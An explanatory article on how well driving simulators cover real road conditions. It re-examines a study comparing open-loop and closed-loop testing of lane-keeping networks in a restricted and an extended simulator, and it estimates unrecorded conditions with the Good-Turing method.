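# How well driving simulators cover the rare and varied conditions of real roads

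## What a driving simulator tests and what it leaves out

A driving simulator is a computer program that models roads, traffic, weather, sensors and the motion of a car, so that engineers can test a driving system without putting a vehicle on the road. Developers rely on simulators because road testing alone cannot show whether an automated car is safe enough. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, point out that demonstrating with statistical confidence a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that a software change may require new evidence. Road tests also expose other people to the failures testers are looking for. In a simulator, a tester can create a blizzard and repeat it with a different car ahead without endangering anyone.

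A simulator can test driving in a blizzard only if its builders made blizzards possible in the program. Testers run only some of the conditions that the builders included, and real roads produce others that nobody thought to include. The more conditions go untested, the weaker a good simulator result is as evidence of safety.

### A lane-keeping network and its scenarios

A neural network controller is a trained network whose output steers or drives a car, either directly from camera images or as part of a larger driving system. For example, a lane-keeping controller computes a steering angle from an image recorded by a camera behind the windshield, and the car steers accordingly, many times a second. The car under the network's control is called the ego vehicle to distinguish it from the other cars in the scene. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues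 (2016) built a well-known lane-keeping controller at the chip company NVIDIA. They collected about 72 hours of human driving and adjusted the network until its steering commands were close to the drivers' own.

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three networks of this kind, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, in the commercial simulator PreScan. They first listed 32 attributes that a tester could set there, including the type of road, the weather, the speed of the ego vehicle and the presence of buildings. Each attribute has a list of allowed values, and constraints rule out some combinations (for instance, no car may exceed 20 km/h on a steep curved road). Together, these attributes, values and constraints make up the domain model. Choosing a value for each attribute produces a scenario that the simulator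 can run as a test. The scenario describes a road, its conditions and its road users over a period of time.

The domain model belongs to the simulator, while the driving system has its own operational design domain, a list of the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes the term from the engineering standard SAE J3016. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, uses nearly the same wording. An operational design domain can be narrow. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h, and its tests include an obstacle on a ramp behind a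 curve. A simulator used to test such a car therefore needs to include ramps but not motorways.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

In open-loop testing, the tester feeds the network a fixed series of images, so the network's output doesn't affect which image comes next. The tester compares each steering angle with the correct one, usually the angle a human driver chose. The score is usually the average size of the error. In closed-loop testing, the network's output steers the car, and the car's new position determines the next image. The score can then measure how well the network drives. Ul Haq and colleagues, for example, measured how far the car strayed from the centre of its lane, and counted 1.5 metres as leaving it.

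The two methods can produce opposite results on the same scenario. In one of their scenarios, the steering error was below 1° on every image, but the car still left its lane. They calculated that at 30 km/h, an error of 2.5° moves the car a metre sideways in 2.7 seconds. By the same calculation, a steady error of 1° takes about seven seconds to do so. These errors don't accumulate in open-loop testing, because each image puts the car back where the human driver had it.

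Across 90 scenarios, Autumn passed the open-loop test but failed the closed-loop test in 40, Chauffeur in 57 and Komanda in 53. The reverse happened only twice across all three systems, both times on a road too short for the drift to show. A large open-loop error was therefore a dependable warning of closed-loop failure, but a small one revealed little about the closed-loop result.

A car that has drifted also sends its network images unlike those in the training data, and the network may then make more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on this effect. Suppose a network that imitates an expert makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. If its mistakes didn't affect which situations it met later, it would make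 about Tε of them over T steps. When they do, the number can reach T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, the expected number of mistakes rises from about 0.1 to as many as 10.

This is a worst case, and a network that has learned to recover does better. Bojarski and colleagues added shifted and rotated images to their training data, each with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds, because without them the car would slowly drift off the road. With continuous outputs such as steering angles, the worst-case error can also grow faster than quadratically. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs problems in which the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, up to a ceiling.

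Larger and newer driving models have the same weakness. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded moment, four leading models planned 86 to 95% of turns acceptably. When the same four models had to drive turns in simulators reconstructed from real recordings, they passed between 9 and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even under a more lenient rule. The turns were drivable, since the recorded human drive passed 88 to 100% of them. For one model, the researchers could observe that errors compounded. Its plans went outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2 to 3% of frames when the car was where the human had been, and on 12% when the model continued from its own positions.

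Open-loop scores still have some use. They are easy to compute and repeatable, and some predict closed-loop performance better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, found no significant correlation between plain distance error and closed-loop performance, but a rank correlation of 0.90 for NAVSIM's score, which also accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress. That correlation is based on eight systems and reflects only their order. A score can rank systems roughly correctly without revealing that none of them turns reliably.

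A closed-loop result depends on the simulator as well as the model being tested. One model that Gao and colleagues tested passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another.

### Where the images come from

Simulators differ in how they produce the next image. A hand-built engine such as CARLA or PreScan works much like a video game. People model its roads, vehicles and weather explicitly, and a tester can adjust each one separately. Replay uses recordings of real driving, either unchanged or altered to match the car's new position. A generative model is a neural network trained on recorded driving to produce new scenes. If it also generates how a scene develops, it is called a world model.

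*From Model-Based to Data-Driven Simulation* (Mütsch, Gremmelmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes the tradeoffs between these approaches. Unaltered replay looks real but offers little variety and cannot respond to the car. Hand-built engines respond and are easy to control, but each new object or place takes much manual work. Learned simulators need less of that work but give the tester less control. These approaches are often combined. Bojarski and colleagues tested their network on recorded video, which they warped to match the network's steering. The warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the ego vehicle drives freely through simulated images, but the other road users follow their recorded paths and never react to it.

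### Four sets of conditions

Four sets of conditions matter for any driving simulator: those that occur on real roads, those that someone has recorded, those that the simulator can produce, and those included in a test campaign. A made-up example with five conditions shows how these sets relate.

| Condition | Occurs on real roads | Recorded | Simulator can produce it | Campaign ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
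| Sun | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rain | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Snow | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Flooded road | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dark traffic lights | yes | no | no | no |

The simulator and the recordings cover some of the same conditions, but only the recordings include a flooded road, and only the simulator includes snow. The testers can run the missing rain tests this afternoon. They have footage of the flooded road, but an engineer must extend the simulator before they can test it. They have run the snow tests but have no recorded driving in snow to compare the results with. Neither set includes dark traffic lights, so the testers would find no reminder of that condition in their own material.

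The recordings that Ul Haq and colleagues used for testing contained only sunny weather. Their simulator could also produce rain and snow, but not the bumps in the real road. Because it could produce weather missing from the recordings, they were able to run one version restricted to observed conditions and another extended beyond them. Which conditions count as observed depends on the recordings used, since the NVIDIA drivers recorded fog, snow, rain and low sun in their 72 hours.

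A test campaign also cannot run every scenario that a simulator can produce. The 32 attributes allow more than 2³² combinations, or over four billion. A run took up to 20 or 30 minutes. At 20 minutes per run, a single computer would need more than 160,000 years to run them all.

### Coverage, diversity, realism and representativeness

Four properties of a set of simulator tests can vary separately, though writers on simulation often blur them when they praise tests as broad or lifelike. Coverage is the share of a stated set of conditions that the tests have included. Diversity is how much the tests differ from one another, whether or not they match anything on real roads. Realism is how closely the simulated images, road users and events resemble their real counterparts. Representativeness is whether conditions appear in the tests as often as they do on real roads.

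Suppose an engineer adds the flooded road and the dark traffic lights to the simulator, so that all five conditions are available. Suppose also that real driving is 90% sun, 9.9% rain and 0.1% everything else, half of that snow. Five tests, one per condition, on the same empty straight road in crude graphics, cover all five conditions. But they have little diversity or realism, and they overrepresent snow, which makes up a fifth of the tests but only 0.05% of real driving. A program that generates spiral roads, green skies and lanes full of furniture produces diverse tests, but they may never include any of the five conditions. One recorded minute of sunny driving, run a hundred times, is realistic, but it isn't diverse or representative and covers only one condition. Ten crude tests on the same straight road, nine in sun and one in rain, are about as representative as ten tests can be, but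 they miss the other three conditions.

There is a trade-off here between making the tests representative and covering rare conditions. A representative set would need about two thousand runs to include, on average, one with snow.

A coverage figure also means little unless the reader knows what it is a share of. The 90 scenarios that Ul Haq and colleagues ran cover every pair of attribute values but only about two in a hundred million of all combinations. Leaving a condition out of the domain model does not lower either figure.

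Mütsch and colleagues distinguish between realism of content (roads, objects, surroundings), behaviour (how other road users move) and perception (what the sensors pick up). A simulator can do well on one and badly on another. The resulting reality gap is the difference between what happens in simulation and in the corresponding real situation. How much this gap changes a test's result is a separate question from how realistic the images look.

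### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

The purpose of a test determines which of these properties the tester needs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally distinguishes two purposes. Let x be a sequence of disturbances, such as sudden rain or a car cutting in, and let f(x) be what happens when the system meets them. Finding a failure, or falsification, means finding any x for which f(x) breaks a safety rule. Estimating the probability of failure means computing how often f(x) breaks the rule when x occurs with its real-world probability, p(x).

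Falsification does not use p(x). It needs a simulator that can produce a wide range of conditions and is realistic enough that a failure is not caused by a defect in the simulator. One genuine failure counts as a result, however odd the conditions, but it is a limited result. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to settle on a single failure, perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leave the others unexplored.

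Estimating a failure rate requires more of the simulator. Its passes have to be as trustworthy as its failures, since a simulated pass that would have been a real crash makes the estimate too low. The estimate also requires p(x), the frequency of each condition on real roads. If a network fails only in snow, its failure rate is 20% on the five-test suite above but 0.05% on the road, using the same invented figures. Autumn's closed-loop driving was unacceptable in 76 of the 90 scenarios that Ul Haq and colleagues ran, but this doesn't predict its failure rate on the road, because they chose the scenarios to combine attribute values, not to match how often those values occur.

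A tester who knows how often each condition occurs on real roads can correct for this by weighting the results accordingly. The tester can get the frequency of rain from recordings. The recordings in the example contain no dark traffic lights, so the tester would have to get that frequency from another source, such as a utility's records of power cuts, or guess it.

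## An experiment that restricted a simulator to observed conditions

Before comparing open-loop with closed-loop testing, Ul Haq and colleagues checked whether images from the PreScan simulator were good enough to test with. Their three networks had learned to steer from real camera images, so a failure in the simulator might be caused by its graphics rather than by a flaw in the networks' driving. The researchers restricted the simulator to conditions that appeared in a real recording and checked whether the networks made errors of similar size on simulated and real images. They judged the errors similar enough, removed the restriction, and ran their main experiment with rain, snow and fog included.

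*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) tested two networks, and the 2021 journal version added a third network and more scenarios. The figures below come from the journal version unless otherwise noted. The networks are now a decade old and a poor guide to how well current cars drive. The design is still instructive because it uses the same simulator with and without the restriction, and the evidence for the two setups is very different.

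### Three networks and one sunny video

The networks came from a 2016 competition to predict a human driver's steering angle from dashboard camera images. Udacity, the online education company that ran the competition, supplied a training video of 33,808 images and a test video of 5,614. At 20 images per second, the test video lasts four minutes and 41 seconds, all of it in sunshine.

Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda all contain a convolutional network, which picks out visual patterns such as lane edges. Autumn first computes how parts of the image move from one frame to the next (the optical flow), and uses only the bottom half of the image. Chauffeur also crops its images, and adds a recurrent network, which carries information forward from the previous 100 images. Komanda has a recurrent network too, but uses the whole image.

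Udacity recorded steering angles as numbers, which Ul Haq and colleagues treated as running from −1 to 1. Following an earlier paper, they took 1 to mean 25° to the right, but admitted in a footnote that they had found no explicit information about the unit. *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* (2019), which also uses Udacity data, treats the numbers as steering wheel angles in radians. On that reading, 0.1 would be 5.7° instead of 2.5°, and would refer to the steering wheel, which turns much further than the car's front wheels. The choice of unit doesn't affect comparisons between the raw numbers, but it does affect any conversion into degrees of road curvature or metres of drift.

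On the test video, the average absolute error was 0.034 for Autumn, 0.055 for Chauffeur and 0.039 for Komanda. Chauffeur performed worse than it had in the competition. Its root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.092, compared with a published 0.058. The researchers attributed this to differences in software versions.

### Matching simulated drives to the video

Ul Haq and colleagues looked for simulated drives that happened to resemble parts of the recorded drive. The most direct check would have been to rebuild the recorded drive in the simulator and compare the two frame by frame, but they considered it impossible to extract the necessary settings from the video.

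They first checked the video by eye and noted which values of the 32 attributes appeared in it. They created the restricted simulator by fixing the attributes to those values, which left only sunny weather. They then used it to generate 100 random scenarios, each of which gave a series of images. The simulator labeled every image with a correct steering angle, calculated from the shape of the road.

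For each simulated drive, they then searched the video for a stretch where the human driver had steered in a similar way. A tester cannot set the steering angle in PreScan directly, because it follows from the road, so a close match had to come from searching. Suppose a simulated drive has n frames with correct steering angles s₁ to sₙ, and call the driver's angles in the video r₁ to r₅₆₁₄. A stretch of video counted as comparable if it met three conditions:

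1. It had the same number of frames, n.
2. Its starting point x was the one that made the total difference in steering, the sum of |sⱼ − rₓ₊ⱼ| over all n frames, as small as possible.
3. That total, divided by n, was at most 0.1, or 2.5° on the researchers' reading of the unit.

The researchers aligned each simulated drive with the part of the video where the steering agreed best, and accepted the match if the average disagreement was small enough. They chose a limit of 0.1 after preliminary trials, because a lower limit would have left many drives unmatched and a higher one would have allowed poor matches. With this limit, they matched 92 of the 100 drives.

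In one illustrated pair, the two steering angles coincide at frame 40 and differ most, by 0.1115, at frame 112. The simulated steering is smooth, while the human driver's fluctuates. The real and simulated images show a similar road and similar oncoming traffic at frame 40, but at frame 112 the buildings and trees have visibly different shapes. The researchers did not try to match colours, but when they converted the real images to a single colour, the networks' predictions changed by no more than 0.006° on average.

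### How closely the errors agreed

Each network then predicted steering angles for both halves of every pair. The researchers averaged its absolute errors separately over the simulated drive and the matching stretch of video. They called the results consistent if the two averages differed by no more than 0.1.

| Network | Average error on the real test video | Average difference between simulated and real error | Pairs within 0.1 |
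|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.034 | 0.027 | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 0.055 | 0.080 | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 0.039 | 0.023 | 96.7% |

All three average differences were below 0.1, so Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that simulated images were a reliable alternative to real ones for testing these networks.

Chauffeur failed the check on 31 of the 92 pairs, each time with a larger error on the simulated images. In several cases its error exceeded 0.2 on drives where the other two networks stayed below 0.1. The researchers suggest that Chauffeur had become too dependent on the texture of real photographs, and that Autumn avoided this because it converts images to optical flow before using them. That is plausible for Autumn, but it doesn't explain why Komanda had the smallest difference of the three, since they describe no such step for it. Chauffeur was also the least accurate of the three on real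 images, and the researchers found it generally inaccurate on curves, so texture may not fully explain its failures.

### What a tolerance of 0.1 lets through

The tolerance is large compared with the errors themselves. Autumn's average error on the real video was 0.034, so on a typical stretch its simulated error could reach 0.134, about four times as much, and still count as consistent. Two results could also count as consistent when one is acceptable and the other is not. Later in the study, an average error is acceptable only if it is below 0.1, so a network with an error of 0.04 on a real stretch and 0.12 on its simulated counterpart would pass on the first and fail on the second.

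The average differences are more reassuring, at least for Autumn and Komanda, whose differences would fit within half the tolerance. Even so, the average difference as a share of the model's error on the real video is about 60% for Komanda, about 80% for Autumn, and about 145% for Chauffeur.

The tolerance also mostly limits simulated errors that are too high. An average absolute error cannot fall below zero, so wherever the real error is under 0.1, the simulated error cannot be more than 0.1 too low. Even a simulator so easy that the network made no mistakes would pass on every such stretch. The researchers interpreted Chauffeur's larger simulated errors as a sign that the simulator was conservative, meaning it would raise false alarms more often than it would hide failures. But because the real error averaged 0.055, their test had little chance of showing that the simulator hid failures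 more often.

A network that ignored its camera and always steered straight ahead, with an output of 0, would pass the test on all 92 pairs, which none of the real networks managed. Its error on any frame would be the size of the correct angle, |s| on the simulated frame and |r| on the real one. Those two sizes differ by at most |s − r|, which the third matching condition keeps to an average of 0.1 or less, so the network's two average errors would also differ by at most 0.1. The test can still detect a network that reacts badly to simulated graphics, as it did with Chauffeur, but a pass is weak evidence that the simulated images resemble real ones in the ways that matter for steering.

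The matching was also loose. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, steering angles above 3° in the video indicate real curves, while smaller ones mostly come from a human driver's natural wobble on a straight road. The matching limit of 2.5° is close to that boundary and applies to an average. A simulated drive that is half straight and half a 5° curve could therefore match a completely straight stretch of video if the video contained no closer match.

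The 92 pairs are also not 92 separate pieces of evidence. The three conditions allow several simulated drives to match the same stretch of video. The illustrated pair is at least 112 frames long. If the others are about as long, 92 separate stretches would require more than 10,000 frames, but the video has 5,614, so some of the stretches would have to overlap. All of them come from less than five minutes of driving.

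The researchers wanted to know whether they could rely on the simulator for both open-loop and closed-loop testing, but they checked it only in open loop. In closed-loop testing, the car can drift to the edge of its lane and point the wrong way, and the simulator then has to draw the road from there. Because a human was driving, the video contains no views from a car that one of these networks had steered off course, so the agreement, however close, doesn't cover those views. The check also didn't test whether the simulated car responds to steering as a real one would.

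### A second look at the matched pairs

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated the experiment and re-examined its data. Their main objection to the matching was that it never compared the images. In an example from the original paper, the real road has a double yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right. In the simulated partner, the left line is a single broken white one and a shadow hides the right one. A lane-keeping network relies on exactly these features. (They describe the matching as a comparison of the networks' predicted angles, whereas the published conditions use the correct angles, but the objection holds either way.)

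They could recover the predictions and errors for only 31 of the 92 pairs. They compared the whole distribution of errors on the simulated frames with the distribution on the real ones, rather than comparing two averages. Two drives can have similar averages but quite different distributions, for example if one has small errors throughout and the other has only a few large ones. For Autumn, the distributions differed significantly in 30 of the 31 pairs, with a large effect size (the difference was large relative to the spread of the errors). For Chauffeur, they report 24 such pairs in the text and 13 in a table. When they reran the original matching, Autumn had a larger average difference than Chauffeur, 0.08 against 0.06, which reverses the original order. This is another reason for caution about explaining Chauffeur's result by its design.

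Stocco and colleagues still support the original conclusion, based on a different method. They retrained Autumn and Chauffeur for a small remote-controlled car, recorded 31 real drives, and used CycleGAN, an image-translation network, to redraw the real images in a simulator's style. For networks trained on real images, they found no statistically significant difference between errors on the real and redrawn images in 17 of the 31 drives for Autumn and 24 for Chauffeur, and no large differences in the rest. This is good evidence that a change of visual style doesn't necessarily make a steering network less accurate. However, each redrawn image shows the same scene as the original photograph. Testers have no such photograph for a scenario they invent, so the result doesn't directly apply to the scenarios for which a simulator is most useful.

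### Adding rain, snow and fog

For the main experiment, Ul Haq and colleagues switched to the extended domain model, which allowed every attribute value available to them in the simulator. They used it to generate 90 scenarios that together cover every pair of attribute values.

A network passed the open-loop test if its average error was below 0.1, and the closed-loop test if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane. The two tests gave different results in 45.5% of scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda, nearly always because the network passed in open loop and failed in closed loop. In closed loop, Autumn and Komanda each failed 76 of the 90 scenarios, and Chauffeur failed 72.

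The percentages depend heavily on which scenarios the researchers ran. In the conference version, which used 50 random scenarios and the same thresholds, Ul Haq and colleagues found disagreement in 44% of cases for Autumn, close to the later figure, but in only 34% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur failed 24 of the 50 scenarios in open loop, compared with 15 of 90 in the journal version. The direction of the disagreement is a more reliable finding because it was the same in both versions.

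Averaging the errors over a whole drive can also hide a burst of large errors just before the car leaves its lane, because the average includes long stretches where the car is still well inside it. To test this, Stocco and colleagues produced 18 failures for each network in their own simulator. With whole-drive averages, open-loop testing missed 11 of Autumn's failures and nine of Chauffeur's. They then averaged only over the last three seconds before the car left the road, and took the correct angle for each image from the most similar image in the training data. With both changes, open-loop testing missed two of Autumn's failures and none of Chauffeur's.

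The large disagreement in the original study comes partly from its scoring method. The improved method still requires closed-loop testing, because a tester can't know which three seconds to examine until the network has driven.

Ul Haq and colleagues had hoped to find conditions in which the less demanding open-loop test would be enough. They ran more than 700 scenarios, which took about 350 hours of simulation, and used a rule-learning program to find attributes that predicted whether the verdicts would agree. No rule predicted agreement with more than 71% accuracy. The most accurate rule predicted that the verdicts would disagree for Autumn on curved roads, and it was right in about 95% of those scenarios. For Komanda, the predictive attributes were the weather and the presence of buildings, perhaps because Komanda uses the whole image and not just the road. Those rules were only 59% and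 67% accurate, but the restricted simulator could not have provided even this weak evidence about weather, because its weather never changed.

### Failures without a real counterpart

The researchers had no real recordings of rain, snow or fog to compare with these runs. If Autumn leaves its lane in simulated snow, it may be unable to drive in snow, it may cope with real snow but not with PreScan's version, or it may have failed for a reason unrelated to the weather, such as a curve. Running the same road in sunshine would help test the last explanation, but only recordings of real snow could separate the other two. The check on the restricted simulator doesn't help here because it involved no snow, real or simulated.

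Chauffeur's results show that this is a practical concern. Even in sunshine, on drives chosen for their similarity to the video, its simulated error was more than 0.1 too high in a third of the pairs. The study cannot show whether snow would widen or narrow that gap. The networks also had little opportunity to learn about snow, since *Controlling Steering Angle for Cooperative Self-driving Vehicles* describes the Udacity data as sunny and overcast. Real failures in snow would therefore be unsurprising, but this inference comes from the training data, not the simulation.

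How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. The study compared open-loop and closed-loop testing entirely inside the simulator, with the same graphics for both. Even if PreScan's snow looks nothing like real snow, small steering errors on PreScan's images still added up to lane departures that the open-loop score missed. The study doesn't contain the evidence needed to claim that Komanda is unsafe in real rain.

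The check against reality was open-loop and restricted to observed conditions, while all the closed-loop runs used the extended domain model. Running the networks closed-loop under the restricted model, and then on the same roads with the weather changed, would have shown how many failures came from letting the networks drive and how many from the new conditions. The researchers didn't need to separate the two for their own question, but a tester would need to do so to learn what the extra conditions contributed.

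### Two statements about diversity

Ul Haq and colleagues seem to contradict themselves in their discussion. They write that closed-loop testing in a simulator cannot cover every real scenario because simulators cannot express all the complexity and diversity of the real world. A paragraph later, they write that it is impossible to gather sufficiently diverse data on real roads, whereas a simulator can generate it "at a much lower cost and risk".

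The two statements are compatible because the first compares the simulator with everything that happens on real roads, and the second compares it with what a company can afford to record. A simulator such as PreScan, which has snow but no bumpy roads, can be more varied than a particular set of recordings and still less varied than real roads.

The word "sufficiently" is harder to defend. The researchers' industrial partners told them how much labour and money it takes to collect real data, which supports the claim that simulation is cheaper but doesn't establish how much diversity is enough. Their own example is evidence against sufficiency, because a tester using a simulator that cannot change the weather will never find a failure that occurs only in rain, however many scenarios they run.

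The way the researchers built the domain model sets a similar limit. They drew its attributes from the properties they could see in the Udacity test data and the settings available in PreScan. The extended domain model could therefore add to the observed conditions only those that PreScan's developers had already built in.

Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that higher-fidelity simulators could greatly reduce the risk from uncovered scenarios. This would help if higher fidelity meant more kinds of road and weather, but rendering the existing kinds more realistically would not increase coverage. They also note that higher fidelity slows each simulation, so fewer scenarios can be run with the same amount of computing.

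### Newer networks and simulators

Later researchers have replaced most of the old components. In *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images for Testing Autonomous Driving*, Amini and Nejati (2024) retrained Autumn, Chauffeur and two other networks, and switched to the BeamNG simulator. Nejati also co-wrote the original study. This time the networks showed a clear gap in accuracy between the two kinds of images, which image translation narrowed. Translation also brought open-loop results closer to those from simulated driving, which could reduce the number of resource-intensive simulations. But the experiment measured the gap between two artificial sources, because the images that stood in for real ones came from Udacity Jungle, a dataset that was not recorded in the real world.

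In *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems*, Giamattei, Pietrantuono and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier closed-loop study of a state-of-the-art driving system, rather than just a steering network. In the earlier study, a program that learned by trial and error which scenarios to try had outperformed other ways of generating tests, but in the repetition it did no better than choosing scenarios at random. A more sophisticated search of an extended simulator will therefore not necessarily find more failures.

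Researchers have also examined the reliance on a single simulator. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020) repeated a test of a pedestrian-detection system in a second industrial simulator, Pro-SiVIC. The turning tests by Gao and colleagues show how much results can depend on the choice of simulator, even with networks from 2026. Other studies have added physical vehicles. *A Multi Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares simulation, two mixtures of simulated and real testing, and fully real driving on a small car with a camera and a laser scanner.

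Testing a physical car doesn't by itself supply the missing reference for bad weather. Stocco and colleagues drove a remote-controlled car on a real track, but they simulated difficult conditions by digitally altering the camera images, with effects that included blur, noise and weather.

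## What restriction gains and what it gives up

Ul Haq and colleagues could check their restricted simulator against real driving, but not the conditions they added in the extended one. Anyone who tests a driving system in simulation meets the same choice. The case against relying on a restricted simulator has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A tester can check a simulated result only where real data exist for the same conditions.
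2. Restricting the simulator to observed conditions keeps its tests where such data exist.
3. Real driving includes conditions outside the recordings.
4. Failures may be more common in those conditions.
5. A pass in the restricted simulator is therefore weak evidence about how the car will drive in them.

A direct check needs real data from the same conditions. Without that data, an engineer can still check parts of the simulator separately, for example by comparing simulated braking distances with those measured on a wet test track. This gives evidence about braking in rain, but doesn't show whether the network finds lane markings as well in simulated rain as it would in real rain.

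Restricting a simulator to observed conditions makes it possible to check its accuracy, but someone still has to do so. A simulator can fail that check even in an observed condition, as PreScan did on many of Chauffeur's sunny drives.

Restricting each attribute separately can also let unobserved combinations through. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, a 2026 essay by the engineer Philip Koopman, gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it round. A list of observed objects would include the person, the pole and the sign in both cases.

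Real driving clearly includes unrecorded conditions. Koopman mentions stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to crossing jet fighters. It is still unclear how much of driving such conditions make up.

Failures may be more common in conditions that were never recorded. One reason is that developers often draw training and test data from the same recordings, so a condition missing from the tests is probably missing from the training too. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data lacked rain and construction zones. But some unrecorded conditions are easy. For example, an empty road under an unusually shaped bridge may be new to the network but no harder than any other empty road.

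The conclusion follows, but the value of a restricted pass still depends on how often the car meets unrecorded conditions and how badly it drives in them.

### How far the failure rate can move

Suppose a tester divides driving into ten-second segments and sorts them into types. Let u be the unseen mass, the probability that the next segment is of a type not yet recorded. Let p_in be the probability that the car fails in a segment of a recorded type, and p_out the probability that it fails in a segment of an unrecorded one. The next segment is of a recorded type with probability 1 − u and of an unrecorded type with probability u, so the overall probability of failure is

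p = (1 − u) × p_in + u × p_out.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) derives the same decomposition for the accuracy of machine learning systems in general. It holds for any network because it only splits an average into two parts.

A perfect restricted simulator would give the exact value of p_in but no information about p_out, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall rate could then be anywhere from (1 − u) × p_in to (1 − u) × p_in + u. More tests in the restricted simulator cannot narrow this range.

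An extended simulator can narrow the range of possible overall failure rates if its results are roughly right. Suppose its estimate of p_out, the failure rate in unrecorded conditions, is off by at most b. If those conditions make up a share u of road segments, the overall rate can vary by about 2bu instead of u. For example, if u is 0.4%, the estimate of p_out is 1% and b is half a percentage point, unrecorded conditions add between 2 and 6 failures per 100,000 segments. Without the extended simulator, they could add anything from 0 to 400.

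Establishing b is difficult because it would take real data from the unrecorded conditions, which would then no longer be unrecorded. The tester can instead assume that the simulator is about as accurate in snow as in sunshine, but this assumption most needs checking, and the narrower range holds only if it is true.

The formula also shows a benefit of restriction, because it weights an error in p_in by 1 − u and an error in p_out by only u. When u is 0.4%, an error in p_in changes the overall rate 249 times as much as an equal error in p_out. A tester estimating a failure rate therefore has good reason to get the observed conditions right first, even if the most alarming failures occur in other conditions.

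### Finding failures without knowing their frequency

p_in and p_out are averages over many types of segment, weighted by how often each type occurs. Suppose the only unrecorded conditions are ice, in which the car fails half the time, and dust storms, in which it fails 1% of the time. If nine tenths of the unrecorded segments are icy, p_out is about 45%. If one tenth are, p_out is about 6%. The extended simulator can supply the two failure rates, but not the proportions of ice and dust storms.

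A tester who is only looking for failures can ignore how often each situation occurs on real roads. The self-driving truck company Kodiak uses one tool to estimate how often its trucks would collide and another to search for situations in which they would. A single tool would do neither job well, because tests chosen at their natural frequency find few failures. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another, where random testing may use almost all of its tests on safe combinations of speed and distance.

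When recordings show how often a condition occurs, a tester can estimate its frequency and its danger separately. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that multiplies the frequency of a triggering condition by the probability that the system fails when it occurs. The frequency could come from recordings and the probability from a simulator. If each estimate is an upper limit with 97.5% confidence, the product is an upper limit with at least 95% confidence. For a condition that no one has recorded, the method has no frequency estimate to use.

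### Estimating the unseen mass

Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good found a way to estimate how much is missing from a set of recordings using the recordings themselves, which Good published in 1953. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem they were solving. If each type's estimated probability is its share of the sample, no probability is left for types that were not recorded.

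The Good-Turing estimate of u is the number of types that appear exactly once, divided by the number of observations. To see why, take one segment out of the recordings and ask whether it would have been a surprise to someone who had only the others. It would have been if it was the sole example of its type. Repeating this for every segment gives one surprise for each type that appears once. The next segment should be a surprise about as often. (Each removal leaves one segment fewer to compare with, so the estimate is slightly too high on average, but by no more than one divided by the number of observations.)

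Suppose a company has recorded 100,000 ten-second segments, or about 278 hours of driving, and 400 types of segment appear only once. Then u is 400 divided by 100,000, or 0.4%, so the car will meet an unrecorded type about every 42 minutes.

Suppose also that p_in is 1 in 100,000. If the car drives equally well in unrecorded conditions, the overall rate is also 1 in 100,000. If it failed in all of them, the rate would be about 401 in 100,000, or about 400 times as high. Failure in every new situation is not a realistic expectation, but failure in just one unrecorded segment out of 400 would double the overall rate.

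Each missing type is probably very rare, because a type that makes up more than about 3 in 100,000 segments would have had a 95% chance of appearing in a sample of this size. But together, the missing types make up 400 in 100,000 segments.

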